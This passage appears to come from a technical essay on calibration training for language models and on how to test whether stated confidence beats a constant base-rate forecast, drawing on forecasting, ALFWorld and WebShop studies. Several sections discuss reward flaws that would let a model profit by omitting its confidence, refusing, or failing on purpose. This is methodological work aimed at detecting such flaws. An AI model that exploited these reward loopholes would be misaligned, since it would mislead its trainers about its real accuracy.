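Levy trained Qwen2.5 models on the prices of the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the cross-entropy between its forecasts and the market prices fell from 1.66 to 0.42 (lower is better). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model without this training, scored 0.62. These figures measure agreement with the market, which the small model was trained to predict, so they do not show that it was better at forecasting the events themselves.

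Lee and colleagues object that a model trained only on prices can hardly surpass the market. Many models are still considerably less accurate than the market. In the 2025 Polymarket study, the market's prices had a Brier loss of 0.151, compared with 0.190 for the trained model, so copying the prices exactly would have been a large improvement.

The model's forecasts nevertheless contained some information that the prices lacked. In a simulation, betting one share on every question according to its forecasts made a profit of $52 on $433 staked. Nearly all of the profit came from questions on which the market was unsure. Training on prices alone would not reward a model for such disagreements with the market.

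Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using prices and outcomes together. A target halfway between the two has half the price's bias, 0.025 in the example. If the price does not vary, the target also has a quarter of the outcome's variance, about 0.05 instead of 0.21.

### An empirical win rate as the target

When similar situations recur often, their past outcomes can supply a training target without a market. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state the probability that the team with the ball will win an American football game in progress. Training failed when the reward was based on the game's actual result. The researchers attribute this to the noise in single results and to the model's written reasoning, which became incoherent as training adjusted the final probability. Another likely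 difficulty is that all the plays in a game share the same result, so the data set contains far fewer independent outcomes than plays.

Singh and colleagues replaced the game's result as the training target with the share of past games that teams had won from similar game states. They also stopped the reward from changing the reasoning, either by having the model state a probability directly or by excluding the reasoning from the updates. When the model stated a probability directly, its forecasts were as well calibrated as the betting market's. This method changed both the target and the treatment of the reasoning, so its success does not show how much the new target contributed.

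An average over 100 independent past games with a win probability of 0.3 has a variance of 0.0021, compared with 0.21 for a single result. However, grouping games can bias the target. If a group contains two kinds of game state, with win probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, the target is about 0.3 for both, and the model gets the highest reward by stating 0.3 even if it can tell them apart. Narrower groups reduce this bias but contain fewer games, which makes the target noisier.

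The model therefore cannot learn from the reward to distinguish between cases in the same group. A table of estimates based on the same inputs matched the Brier score of Singh and colleagues' language model, as did a much larger model without this training. The market did slightly better, which the researchers attribute to live information about the game that the models did not have.

Wider groups make the target less noisy but also bring it closer to a constant. If all the questions were in one group, every target would be the base rate, and always predicting that rate would earn the full reward.

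## A text-game agent's confidence compared with the base rate

An agent can also forecast its own success while working on a task. If it usually fails, a constant forecast close to zero has a low Brier loss, so training can seem to teach the agent more than it does.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent receives a goal, such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. At each step it picks one action from a list and then states its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the episode will end in success. The episode's final result is the outcome y for every step. According to *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026), baseline methods succeed on 20% to 95% of ALFWorld tasks, depending on which of six types the task is, so the agent should be able to infer something about its chances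 from the goal alone.

In each of 120 training iterations, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks, with at most 30 steps per attempt. The training pool held 45 tasks on which the untrained agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. The test used 128 other tasks. A step's advantage is the attempt's outcome minus the group's success rate, plus the step's own reward minus the group's average reward, without division by the standard deviation. The step's reward is 0.2 for a correctly formatted confidence, plus a calibration term, plus 0.1 times an extra term. Hathidara compared five versions:

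- Format only: no calibration term and no extra term
- Brier + spread: 1 − (c − y)², with the extra term 4c(1 − c), which is highest at c = 0.5
- Balanced Brier + spread: the same, but with successes and failures reweighted so that both count equally within a group of six attempts
- Brier + dispersion: the extra term is min(1, 4(c − c̄)²), where c̄ is the group's mean confidence
- Balanced Brier + dispersion: both changes together

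No run used the Brier reward without an extra term, and each version had only one training run. The agent succeeded in 19% to 20% of test episodes in every run, about as often as before training, so there is no sign of confidence gaming.

### Loss over all steps

Before training, the agent's mean confidence was 0.475, although only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful episodes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also reports overconfidence in every model tested. The four calibration rewards cut ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and Brier loss from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054.

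However, always stating 0.057 would give an ECE of zero and a Brier loss of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054. Switching to that constant would have achieved at least 95% of each run's reduction in Brier loss. The table shows each run's skill, calculated from the reported losses. It uses two base rates because the share of successful steps varied from 0.046 to 0.057 across the runs, and Hathidara gives only this range.

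| Run | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier loss | Skill if base rate is 0.057 | Skill if base rate is 0.046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.474 | 0.429 | 0.253 | −371% | −477% |
| Brier + spread | 0.161 | 0.115 | 0.052 | 3% | −18% |
| Balanced Brier + spread | 0.163 | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0% | −23% |
| Brier + dispersion | 0.085 | 0.054 | 0.044 | 18% | 0% |
| Balanced Brier + dispersion | 0.082 | 0.053 | 0.047 | 13% | −7% |

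The two dispersion runs clearly beat the constant prediction at the higher base rate, but no run does at the lower one. Hathidara likewise attributes much of the fall in ECE and Brier loss to the agent learning the base rate, and looks for evidence of discrimination in AUROC and in the success rate of the most confident steps.

A single constant is also a weak baseline here, because the step number alone helps predict success. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, note that ALFWorld attempts usually fail by running out of steps. Only 5.7% of steps belong to the 20% of episodes that succeeded, so if every failed attempt lasted all 30 steps, the successful ones must have averaged about seven. The success rate would then be 0.20 for the first three steps and about 0.04 for later ones. Using these two rates as the confidence, without reading the task, would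 give a Brier loss of 0.051, slightly better than either spread run.

### Loss over the first three steps

An early warning is more useful than a late one, and the step number hardly matters over the first three steps. The untrained agent's base rate over those steps is 0.201, so the best constant prediction has a loss of 0.161. The last column of the table uses each run's share of successful episodes as its base rate, since nearly every episode should last at least three steps.

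| Run | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier loss | Skill if base rate is 0.201 | Skill with own base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.477 | 0.277 | 0.229 | −43% | −43% |
| Format only | 0.476 | 0.290 | 0.229 | −43% | −50% |
| Brier + spread | 0.189 | 0.051 | 0.137 | 15% | 12% |
| Balanced Brier + spread | 0.183 | 0.054 | 0.139 | 13% | 12% |
| Brier + dispersion | 0.110 | 0.116 | 0.140 | 13% | 9% |
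| Balanced Brier + dispersion | 0.100 | 0.133 | 0.157 | 2% | 3% |

All four calibration runs now have a lower loss than the constant prediction, three of them by about 10%. The evidence is not conclusive, because the 95% interval for the Brier + spread loss, 0.107 to 0.168, includes the constant's loss, although that loss would also change with the sample of tasks. Underconfidence reduces the skill of the dispersion runs, whose mean confidence is about 0.1 and success rate about 0.2.

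### Four ways to compare confidences

An agent can beat a constant prediction by telling easy tasks from hard ones, by telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, or by noticing that an episode has gone on for a long time. In medical statistics, van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) draw a similar distinction in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, between how well a model ranks patients within one hospital and how well it ranks patients from different hospitals. They argue that the within-hospital ranking matters most for deciding whom a hospital should treat.

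*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to several answers to one question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten answers to each of two questions. Nine answers to the first question are right and all ten have a score of 1, while one answer to the second is right and all ten have a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question. If the scores were confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the Brier loss would be 0.09, compared with 0.25 for the best constant, which is a skill of 64%. Yet the confidences would not help choose between two answers to the same question.

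Hathidara computes AUROC in four ways:

| Comparison | What it compares | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | Nothing |
| Between tasks | The same steps, after replacing each confidence with its task's mean | Differences between attempts at one task |
| Within a task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task | Task difficulty |
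| Matched by depth | Attempts at the same task, at the same step number | Task difficulty and step number |

The AUROC pooled over all steps is hard to interpret because ranking earlier steps above later ones gives 0.83 to 0.85 on the trained agents' episodes, higher than the 0.74 to 0.80 from their stated confidence. Over the first three steps, ranking by step in the same way gives 0.50.

### The gain lies between tasks

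These are the AUROCs for the first three steps:

| Run | Pooled | Between tasks | Within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.689 | 0.825 | 0.606 |
| Format only | 0.708 | 0.858 | 0.571 |
| Brier + spread | 0.761 | 0.862 | 0.585 |
| Balanced Brier + spread | 0.765 | 0.856 | 0.657 |
| Brier + dispersion | 0.790 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Balanced Brier + dispersion | 0.737 | 0.848 | 0.587 |

All four calibration rewards raised the pooled AUROC by more than sampling error would explain, and the format reward alone did not. There was no detectable gain within tasks. Each run's figure in the column covers a different set of tasks, because only tasks with both successes and failures count, so the apparent rises in two runs may reflect the change in tasks. On tasks that qualified both before and after training, the within-task AUROC fell slightly in every run, by amounts that chance could explain.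 These comparisons cover only 7 to 13 tasks, so they could easily miss a modest improvement. Matching by depth over all steps showed no clear change either. Hathidara had chosen early within-task AUROC as the main measure before the experiment, and no run met the criterion.

The direct evidence for a gain between tasks is weaker than the overall pattern suggests. Only the Brier + dispersion run clearly increased, by 0.072. The other three calibration runs gained 0.023 to 0.037, about the same as the 0.033 from the format reward alone.

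The first step gives better evidence. In a separate test where the untrained agent always chose its most likely output, it stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 at the first step of all 64 tasks. After training, the pooled AUROC at the first step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while the within-task AUROC stayed near chance. When the agent states its confidence at the first step, it has read the goal and chosen an action but has not seen the result, so it must be judging mainly the task.

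The untrained agent could already rank tasks once it had seen the results of its first actions, and training let it do so sooner. This would explain why only some practical measures improved. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But attempting only the half of the tasks with the highest mean early confidence would give a success rate of 35% to 36%, the same as with the untrained agent.

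It is unclear how much an agent could learn about individual attempts. Zhou and colleagues found that the token probabilities of five reasoning models distinguished between questions better than between right and wrong answers to the same question. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the confidence of agents that research questions on the web had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of an attempt but no more than 0.60 halfway through, partly because the agents often abandoned one line of search for another. Zhang and colleagues report a more favorable result for four larger models, whose stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74 among tasks that the same number of other models had solved. This controls for difficulty less strictly than comparing attempts at the same task.

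Hathidara did find a within-task gain on TextWorld, another text game. Training with Brier + spread raised within-task AUROC by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps, but not over whole episodes. A comparison with a format-only run could not show whether the calibration reward caused the gain.

### What the spread term rewards

Hathidara added the spread term to keep confidence away from 0 and 1. It also moves the optimum, as a short calculation shows. Leaving out terms without c, the expected reward for Brier + spread is

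−(c − p)² + 0.4c(1 − c),

and its derivative, −2(c − p) + 0.4 − 0.8c, is zero at

c = (p + 0.2)/1.4.

This is a weighted average of p and 0.5, with weights of 71% and 29%. The best report is 0.14 when p = 0, 0.29 when p = 0.2, and 0.86 when p = 1. Because it still varies from question to question, a constant earns less than separate reports, but the difference is Var(p)/1.4 instead of Var(p). The reward is no longer proper, and the shift toward 0.5 matters most when success is rare.

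At a base rate of 0.057, the best reports would average 0.18 over all steps. The observed mean of 0.161 is close to this and about three times the base rate. Subtracting the average excess from every confidence would lower the loss by 0.011 to 0.013 and raise the run's skill over all steps to between 12% and 23%, depending on the base rate. The agent's confidence therefore probably does distinguish successes from failures to some extent, though the spread term obscures this. In the first three steps, however, the agent had not reached the optimum of its reward. The best reports would average 0.28 there, but the observed mean was 0.189, almost equal to the actual success rate. During training, the agent's mean confidence fell from 0.71 to about 0.15, and it was still falling late in the run.

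The dispersion term has a different effect. With the group's mean confidence c̄ held fixed, the best report satisfies

c − c̄ = (p − c̄)/0.6,

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. The reward therefore exaggerates each difference from the mean by two thirds, but does not pull confidence toward 0.5. If the agent cannot tell the steps in a group apart, the best report is still p. This fits the lower ECE of the dispersion runs over all steps, about 0.05 compared with 0.11 for the spread runs. Like CARE's rewards for varied confidence values, the term ignores whether the variation has anything to do with success.

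### Reweighting successes and failures

The balanced versions multiply the Brier reward by 0.5/s for a successful attempt and by 0.5/(1 − s) for a failed one, where s is the group's success rate. Suppose k of the six attempts succeed. Each success has a weight of 3/k, so the successes have a total weight of 3, and so do the failures. If the agent cannot tell its attempts apart at a given step and states c in all of them, the part of the group's reward that depends on c is

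−3(1 − c)² − 3c²,

which is highest at c = 0.5. This holds whether one attempt succeeds or five do. The spread term also peaks at 0.5, so it changes nothing. In a mixed group, the reward thus favors the same constant for every task, however easy or hard.

An agent that can tell which of its attempts are more likely to succeed should vary its reported confidence accordingly. In large groups, the odds of the best report are the odds of p, the current attempt's chance of success, divided by the odds of the task's overall success rate. If a task succeeds one time in three and the current attempt has an even chance, the best report is 0.67. The reward therefore encourages the agent to distinguish between attempts at the same task while canceling out the task's difficulty, which makes the absence of a within-task gain more striking.

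Groups with a single outcome bring some of the difficulty back. The formula gives each attempt in such a group a weight of 0.5, so a group of six failures pushes confidence toward 0. Hathidara notes that these groups still occurred, although the training tasks were chosen for their mixed outcomes. Averaging over all possible groups of six, and leaving out the spread term, gives these best reports for an agent that cannot tell attempts apart:

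| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all six fail | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 74% | 0.21 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.68 |

The spread term would raise the first two reports to 0.32 and 0.45. But the balanced Brier + spread run had a mean confidence of 0.183 in the first three steps, almost the same as the 0.189 without reweighting.

Episode length may explain part of this. The calculation applies to a step that all six attempts reach, but failed attempts contribute many more steps than successful ones. If the agent learned one confidence level for the whole episode, with seven steps per success and 30 per failure, the best level in a mixed group would be 0.19, or 0.25 to 0.30 with the spread term. The agent's mean confidence indeed changed little with depth, averaging 0.183 over the first three steps and 0.163 over all steps.

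Reweighting can make a model's probabilities less accurate once training converges. For medical risk models, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports that correcting for class imbalance did not improve the AUROC of logistic regression but made it strongly overestimate the chance of the rarer outcome.

### Rewards that AUROC cannot tell apart

Hathidara also trained the agent offline, on recorded episodes, and compared six calibration rewards on WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent never acted on its own choices in these runs. It earned part of its reward by reproducing the recorded action and was scored on its confidence in the recorded outcome.

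| Reward | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.882 | 0.837–0.921 |
| Brier | 0.864 | 0.822–0.903 |
| Ranking | 0.845 | 0.791–0.894 |
| Absolute error | 0.839 | 0.788–0.887 |
| Logarithmic | 0.828 | 0.770–0.880 |
| Decision | 0.820 | 0.773–0.863 |
| No calibration reward | 0.559 | 0.479–0.636 |

The ranking reward depends on whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The decision reward depends on whether the agent is right to commit to an attempt or abstain. All six intervals overlap, and Hathidara concludes that having a calibration term matters more than its form.

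That conclusion is reasonable for ranking, but it does not extend to the probabilities themselves. The absolute-error reward, which is optimized by a confidence of 0 or 1, still reaches 0.839, although the confidences it produces could be far from the true chances of success.

The training data could also have distorted the agent's stated probabilities, even under a proper rule. Hathidara balanced the WebShop data so that 35% of the examples came from successful episodes, compared with 7.2% of the original steps. If the balancing changed only this share, it multiplied the odds of success by about seven. An agent that learned the balanced data perfectly would then state 0.63 when the true chance of success was 0.2. AUROC would not change, because the confidences would stay in the same order.

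The algorithm made a larger difference than the reward. With the ranking reward and a spread term, RLOO reached AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.88 in two runs, while GRPO reached 0.61 and 0.68. RLOO's leave-one-out average only rescales the advantages, so it is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Because all the responses in a group share one recorded outcome, dividing by the standard deviation might explain it, if the offline version of GRPO did so.

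## How to test whether a constant wins on a given question set

A constant confidence can win because the reward favors it, because the model's chance of success hardly differs between questions, or because the trained model fails to tell the questions apart. It makes sense to test for these causes in that order, since checking the reward takes seconds and checking the model requires a training run.

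### Run the reward code on a grid

The first test runs the reward code on made-up responses. For each true probability p on a grid, say 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 1, compute the expected reward of every report the model could write:

p × (reward if the answer is right) + (1 − p) × (reward if it is wrong).

The next step is to find which report earns the most at each value of p, and whether that report rises with p. The reports tested should include missing, unreadable and out-of-range numbers as well as valid ones. This test follows from the definition of a proper rule. Tan and colleagues give conditions for checking the same thing in a smooth formula, but real code also clips, rounds and fills in missing values.

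The table shows the best report under five versions of the Brier reward. The last two contain deliberate mistakes. In "missing division", the model writes a percentage and the code caps it at 1 without first dividing by 100. In "free omission", a response without a number gets a reward of 0, and any other response gets −(c − y)².

| Version | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
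| Plain Brier | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Only 0, 0.5 and 1 allowed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hathidara's Brier + spread | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Missing division | 0% | 0% | any | 1–100% | 1–100% |
| Free omission | no number | no number | no number | no number | no number |

If only 0, 0.5 and 1 are allowed, the best report is the one nearest to p, consistent with the theorem in *ConfTuner*. A constant 0.5 is then optimal on a set where every p lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The spread term pulls reports toward 0.5, but they still rise with p, so a constant still loses. If percentages aren't divided by 100, every report from 1% to 100% counts as certainty, and no report can beat a constant 100% on a set where p is always above 0.5.

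If leaving out the confidence carries no penalty, the model learns never to state one, and a small bonus for writing a number would not fully fix this. An honest report has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which can be as high as 0.25. With a bonus of 0.2, the model would still score higher by omitting the number whenever p is between 0.28 and 0.72. Hathidara's code avoids this by treating a missing number as 0.5 and giving the 0.2 bonus only for a readable one. Leaving the number out therefore always scores exactly 0.2 less than writing 50.

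Clipping stated confidence before scoring gives every value at or above the cap the same score. *BAS* (2026), which proposes a decision-based score for confidence, uses a cap of 0.9999, which is high enough to do little harm. With a cap of 0.9, the model could state 1 whenever p is 0.9 or more without lowering its expected score.

The grid should also show whether the highest expected reward rises with p, because otherwise the model can gain by failing on purpose. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test with four-option questions, scores a refusal or unreadable reply as a random answer with 25% confidence. This is sensible for a test, since dropping such replies would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. As a training reward, however, it would encourage the model to refuse whenever p is between 0.25 and 0.75, because an honest attempt then has a higher expected Brier loss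 than the 0.1875 for a refusal. Adding RLCR's correctness term would solve the problem. The expected reward would be p² for an attempt and 0.0625 for a refusal, so the model would do better by attempting any question with p above 0.25.

The grid treats each response separately, so it misses problems that arise within a group. Rewards that depend on other responses, such as CARE's or Hathidara's balanced version, must be tested on simulated groups. To detect the bias from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the simulation must compare advantages instead of rewards, as Bereket and Leskovec did. No version of this test can show whether the model will ever try the best report.

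### Estimate how much the questions differ

The second test estimates the variance, across questions, of the model's chance of answering correctly. This variance equals the gain in expected score from giving each question its own probability instead of using the best constant. To run the test, one samples k answers to each question and records the share r that are correct.

The variance of r across questions is too high, because r itself is noisy. On a question with success probability p, it varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/k. The average of r(1 − r) is p(1 − p)(k − 1)/k, so dividing r(1 − r) by k − 1 gives an unbiased estimate of the noise. Therefore

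estimated variance of p = variance of r − mean of r(1 − r)/(k − 1).

Suppose 200 questions with eight answers each have a mean rate of 0.5 and an observed variance of 0.110. The mean of r(1 − r) is 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.110 = 0.140. Dividing it by 7 gives a correction of 0.020, so the estimated true variance is 0.090. The best constant has a Brier loss of 0.25, and stating each question's own probability would lower the loss to 0.16. A model that knew these probabilities could therefore gain at most 36% skill, compared with 44% if the variance were left uncorrected.

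Now suppose that every question is a coin flip, so p is 0.5 for all of them. The observed variance would be about 0.25/8 = 0.031, as if some questions were harder than others. The mean of r(1 − r) would be about 0.219, and a seventh of that is also 0.031, so the corrected variance is zero on average. With 200 questions, the estimate would usually fall between −0.007 and 0.007. If half the questions in the first example had a p of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, it would usually fall between 0.078 and 0.102, so eight answers per question are enough to tell the two sets apart.

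Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the same estimator and tests it on MATH-500 by estimating the variance of the difference between two models' success rates, using 1,000 real answers per question as the truth. With five answers per question and no correction, the relative error was about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Adding questions does not help, because the noise in each r adds the same bias regardless of the number of questions.

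How large k must be depends on the questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is 1/12 and the noise is 1/(6k), so the noise equals the true variance at k = 2 and is a quarter of that variance at k = 8.

Miller also warns against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature zero, a model answering true-or-false questions always gives its more likely answer, so every success probability becomes 0 or 1. In the evenly spread case, the variance would triple to 1/4 and the floor would appear to be zero, although it is 1/6 at the normal temperature. The test should therefore use the temperature at which the model will run.

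Wang offers a rule of thumb for when only the accuracy m is known. On many benchmarks, success rates across questions roughly follow a beta distribution with variance m(1 − m)/2, so stating each question's own probability would halve the best constant's loss. The rule fails when a model is close to guessing on multiple-choice questions, because its chance of success is about the same on every question.

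The floor is only a guide to what a trained model can achieve. The model may never reach the floor if it cannot recognize the hard questions, and it may get below it if it can tell its right answers to a question from its wrong ones. The test does not work for news events, because each event has only one outcome, however many forecasts the model makes.

### Measure skill on held-out questions

The third test compares the trained model with constants on questions it did not train on. The main measure is skill over the best constant, with a bootstrap interval. Each bootstrap sample contains as many questions as the original set, drawn with replacement, and keeps all the answers to each question together. Recomputing the base rate, both losses and the skill on a few thousand samples gives a range of skill values, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. The bootstrap is useful here because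 skill is a ratio whose denominator also varies from sample to sample, though Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average.

If questions come in related groups, the bootstrap should resample whole groups. DROP, for instance, has several questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error of a model's average score. Hathidara resampled whole tasks for the live agent but single steps for the recorded episodes, and notes that resampling single steps understates the uncertainty.

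*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) uses the skill score to evaluate five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The outcome was "yes" for 40% of the questions, so the best constant has a loss of 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 had a loss of 0.227, a skill of 5.7%. The other four models had skills between −41% and −80%, and Nel concludes that most models do worse than the base rate.

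Claude's lead could be due to chance. A rough 95% interval for Claude's skill, calculated from Nel's table of outcomes at each confidence level, runs from about −6% to 17%. Confirming a lead of this size would take about 1,200 questions.

The negative results may come from models misinterpreting the request for confidence rather than from poor forecasting. Nel asked each model for a "yes" or "no" and for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2-XHigh stated a confidence above one half on 299 of the 300 questions, yet 65.3% of its answers were right. Only about 120 of the events happened, so at least 75 of its right answers must have been "no". The model was apparently stating its confidence in its own answer, so the scoring treated a confident, correct "no" as a confident error. Reading a few responses by hand before computing skill would catch this.

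### Use harder constants

The base rate in the training data is a constant that someone could have predicted without seeing the test answers. Its Brier loss is higher than that of the best constant, the test set's base rate, by the squared difference between the two rates, so a difference of 0.05 adds only 0.0025. A model that beats the training constant but not the best constant may have learned only that the new questions are harder or easier overall.

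A model can beat both constants just by recognizing the topic. A baseline with a separate constant for each dataset or topic tests for this. By the variance identity, a single constant's loss exceeds the average loss of the separate constants by the variance of the topics' base rates. This baseline removed most of RLCR's apparent advantage on new subjects.

The table shows the same check for Claude's forecasts in five of Nel's categories. The last two columns are calculated from the reported base rates and losses.

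| Category | Questions | "Yes" outcomes | Claude's Brier loss | Best constant | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 83 | 34.9% | 0.193 | 0.227 | 15% |
| Entertainment | 47 | 36.2% | 0.187 | 0.231 | 19% |
| Elections | 24 | 20.8% | 0.172 | 0.165 | −4% |
| Mentions | 19 | 36.8% | 0.357 | 0.233 | −53% |
| Crypto | 11 | 27.3% | 0.240 | 0.198 | −21% |

Of the five categories, Claude has its lowest loss on elections, but a constant would have done slightly better there because few of the outcomes were "yes". Using one constant per category gives a loss of 0.224 over all 13 categories, just below Claude's 0.227. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, because fitting 13 constants to 300 outcomes would lower the loss by about 0.010 compared with a single constant, even if every category had the same underlying base rate. The actual reduction was 0.016. Taking each category's base rate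 from other questions would remove this advantage.

Some published baselines are too easy to beat. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with each question's success rate, estimated from 100 answers. Its baseline states a random number between 0 and 1 for each question. On this measure, the best constant's loss is the variance of the success rates. The random baseline's loss is higher by the variance of the random numbers, which is 1/12, plus the squared distance between 0.5 and the mean success rate, so the best constant always beats it by at least 0.083.

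Stated confidence can beat a random baseline and still lose to the best constant. On TriviaQA, the stated confidence of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had a loss of 0.272, slightly below the random baseline's 0.275, but the best constant's loss would have been at most 0.191. Across three models and seven datasets, stated confidence beat the random baseline in 17 of 21 cases but lost to the best constant in at least eight.

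*ConfidenceBench* uses the loss of 0.1875 from random guessing at 25% confidence as its baseline. This suits a model that is guessing. For a model that gets 90% of the questions right, the best constant is 90% confidence, which has a loss of 0.09. A loss of 0.15 would therefore beat the benchmark's baseline but still be much worse than that constant.

A simple classifier that sees only the words of the question is harder to beat than a separate constant for each topic. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used one to check probes that predict from a model's internal activations whether its sampled answers to a question will disagree. At the first layer where the probe became informative, it did no better than the word-based classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and task. The same comparison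 for stated confidence would show whether it predicts the model's correctness better than the wording of the question does.

### Shuffle the confidences

A shuffle test checks whether the stated confidences are related to the questions they came from. It reassigns the confidences to the questions at random, recomputes the Brier loss, and repeats this about 1,000 times. For confidence c and outcome y, the loss is (c − y)² = c² − 2cy + y², and shuffling changes only the average of the middle term. The loss therefore rises, on average, by twice the covariance between confidence and outcome. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles have a loss as low as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation for the original loss.

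On the ten questions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the covariance is 0.09, so shuffling the true probabilities raises the expected loss from 0.15 to 0.33, while shuffling a constant prediction leaves its expected loss unchanged.

Passing this test is easier than beating the best constant. With c̄ as the mean confidence and m as the base rate,

Brier loss = m(1 − m) + (c̄ − m)² + Var(c) − 2Cov(c, y).

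A model passes the shuffling test if the covariance is clearly positive. It beats the constant only if twice the covariance also exceeds the variance of the confidences plus the square of their average error. For example, the forecasts of 0.01 and 0.99 in Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic task barely beat a constant, but they would pass the test easily because shuffling would double their loss from 0.245 to 0.49.

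The shuffle test follows from the algebra, and related tests are common in work on probes. Ghosh and colleagues shuffled the labels 20 times and required each probe to beat the shuffled result. Shuffling confidences only within a topic preserves the differences between topics, so it tests what the confidences add beyond those differences. Shuffling among several answers to one question tests whether the model's confidences distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones, much like Hathidara's within-task comparison.

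### Look at AUROC and the number of distinct values

AUROC helps explain a low skill score. If it is well above 0.5, the confidences tend to be higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and they may only need recalibration. If it is close to 0.5, recalibration will not help much.

Counting the distinct confidence values a model states is a quick check for a constant or something close to it. Ghosh and colleagues required at least three, which excluded the base version of Qwen2.5-7B because it used essentially two of the five verbal labels, "certain" and "no idea". However, two values can be enough to beat a constant, as on the ten questions, and a model that states random numbers will pass this check.

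The count of distinct values should cover the whole question set. Wang and colleagues, who developed CalibSFT, counted distinct values among responses to the same question to see how much the model explored during training. By that method, a model that always stated a question's exact success rate would have a count of one, even if success rates differed between questions.

Default values for missing confidences can also look like a constant prediction. On WebShop, only 8% of the untrained agent's responses in Hathidara's offline test had a readable confidence, and the code set the rest to 0.5. The resulting AUROC of 0.502 therefore barely measures the agent's own confidence. Reporting the share of missing values alongside the AUROC would make this clear.

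### Why ECE alone cannot settle the question

A constant can have an ECE of zero, so *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every share of answers that a user might accept. On the ten questions, this average is 0.40 for any constant and about 0.21 for the true probabilities. The code must break ties at random, because if it keeps tied answers in file order and the file lists easy questions first, a constant will appear to rank the answers well.

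A constant prediction can also have a low ECE when it differs from the model's accuracy. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always states a confidence of 1 has an ECE of 0.05.

Trained models can show the same pattern. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares two training methods that usually reached similarly low ECEs. When labels were scarce, one had a lower AUROC than the other, which suggests its confidences stayed close to the average accuracy.

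Ghosh and colleagues show that ECE can reverse a ranking. They compared three sources of confidence on the same 842 test questions, which had a base rate of 0.2815. The skill column and the constant's row are calculated from their figures.

| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier loss | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 0 | 0.202 | 0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.171 | 15% |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.034 | 0.152 | 25% |
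| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.068 | 0.147 | 28% |

The constant has the best ECE and agreement among answers has the worst, but the order is reversed under the Brier loss. Ghosh and colleagues liken the stated confidence to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average, but its skill of 15% is clearly better than such a forecaster's. Some of this skill may reflect differences in accuracy between the ten pooled combinations of model and task, so a separate constant for each combination would be a fairer test.

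Skill should be calculated from the original Brier loss, not from the binned terms of Murphy's decomposition. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that, for stated confidences, the combined terms differed from the actual loss by 0.003 to 0.006 because each of its ten bins held a range of values. An error of that size could hide a small lead over a constant prediction or create a false one.

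### Repeat the tests during training

A model's success rates change as it learns, so the best constant and the floor change too. Suppose a model starts with a 0.8 chance of success on half the questions and 0.2 on the other half. The best constant has a Brier loss of 0.25, and the floor is 0.16. After training, the chances are 0.9 and 0.7, so the best constant's loss is 0.16 and the floor is 0.15. A loss of 0.16 is the lowest that question-by-question forecasts could achieve at the start, but a constant can match it after training. The maximum skill of separate probabilities over the best constant has fallen from 36% to about 6%.

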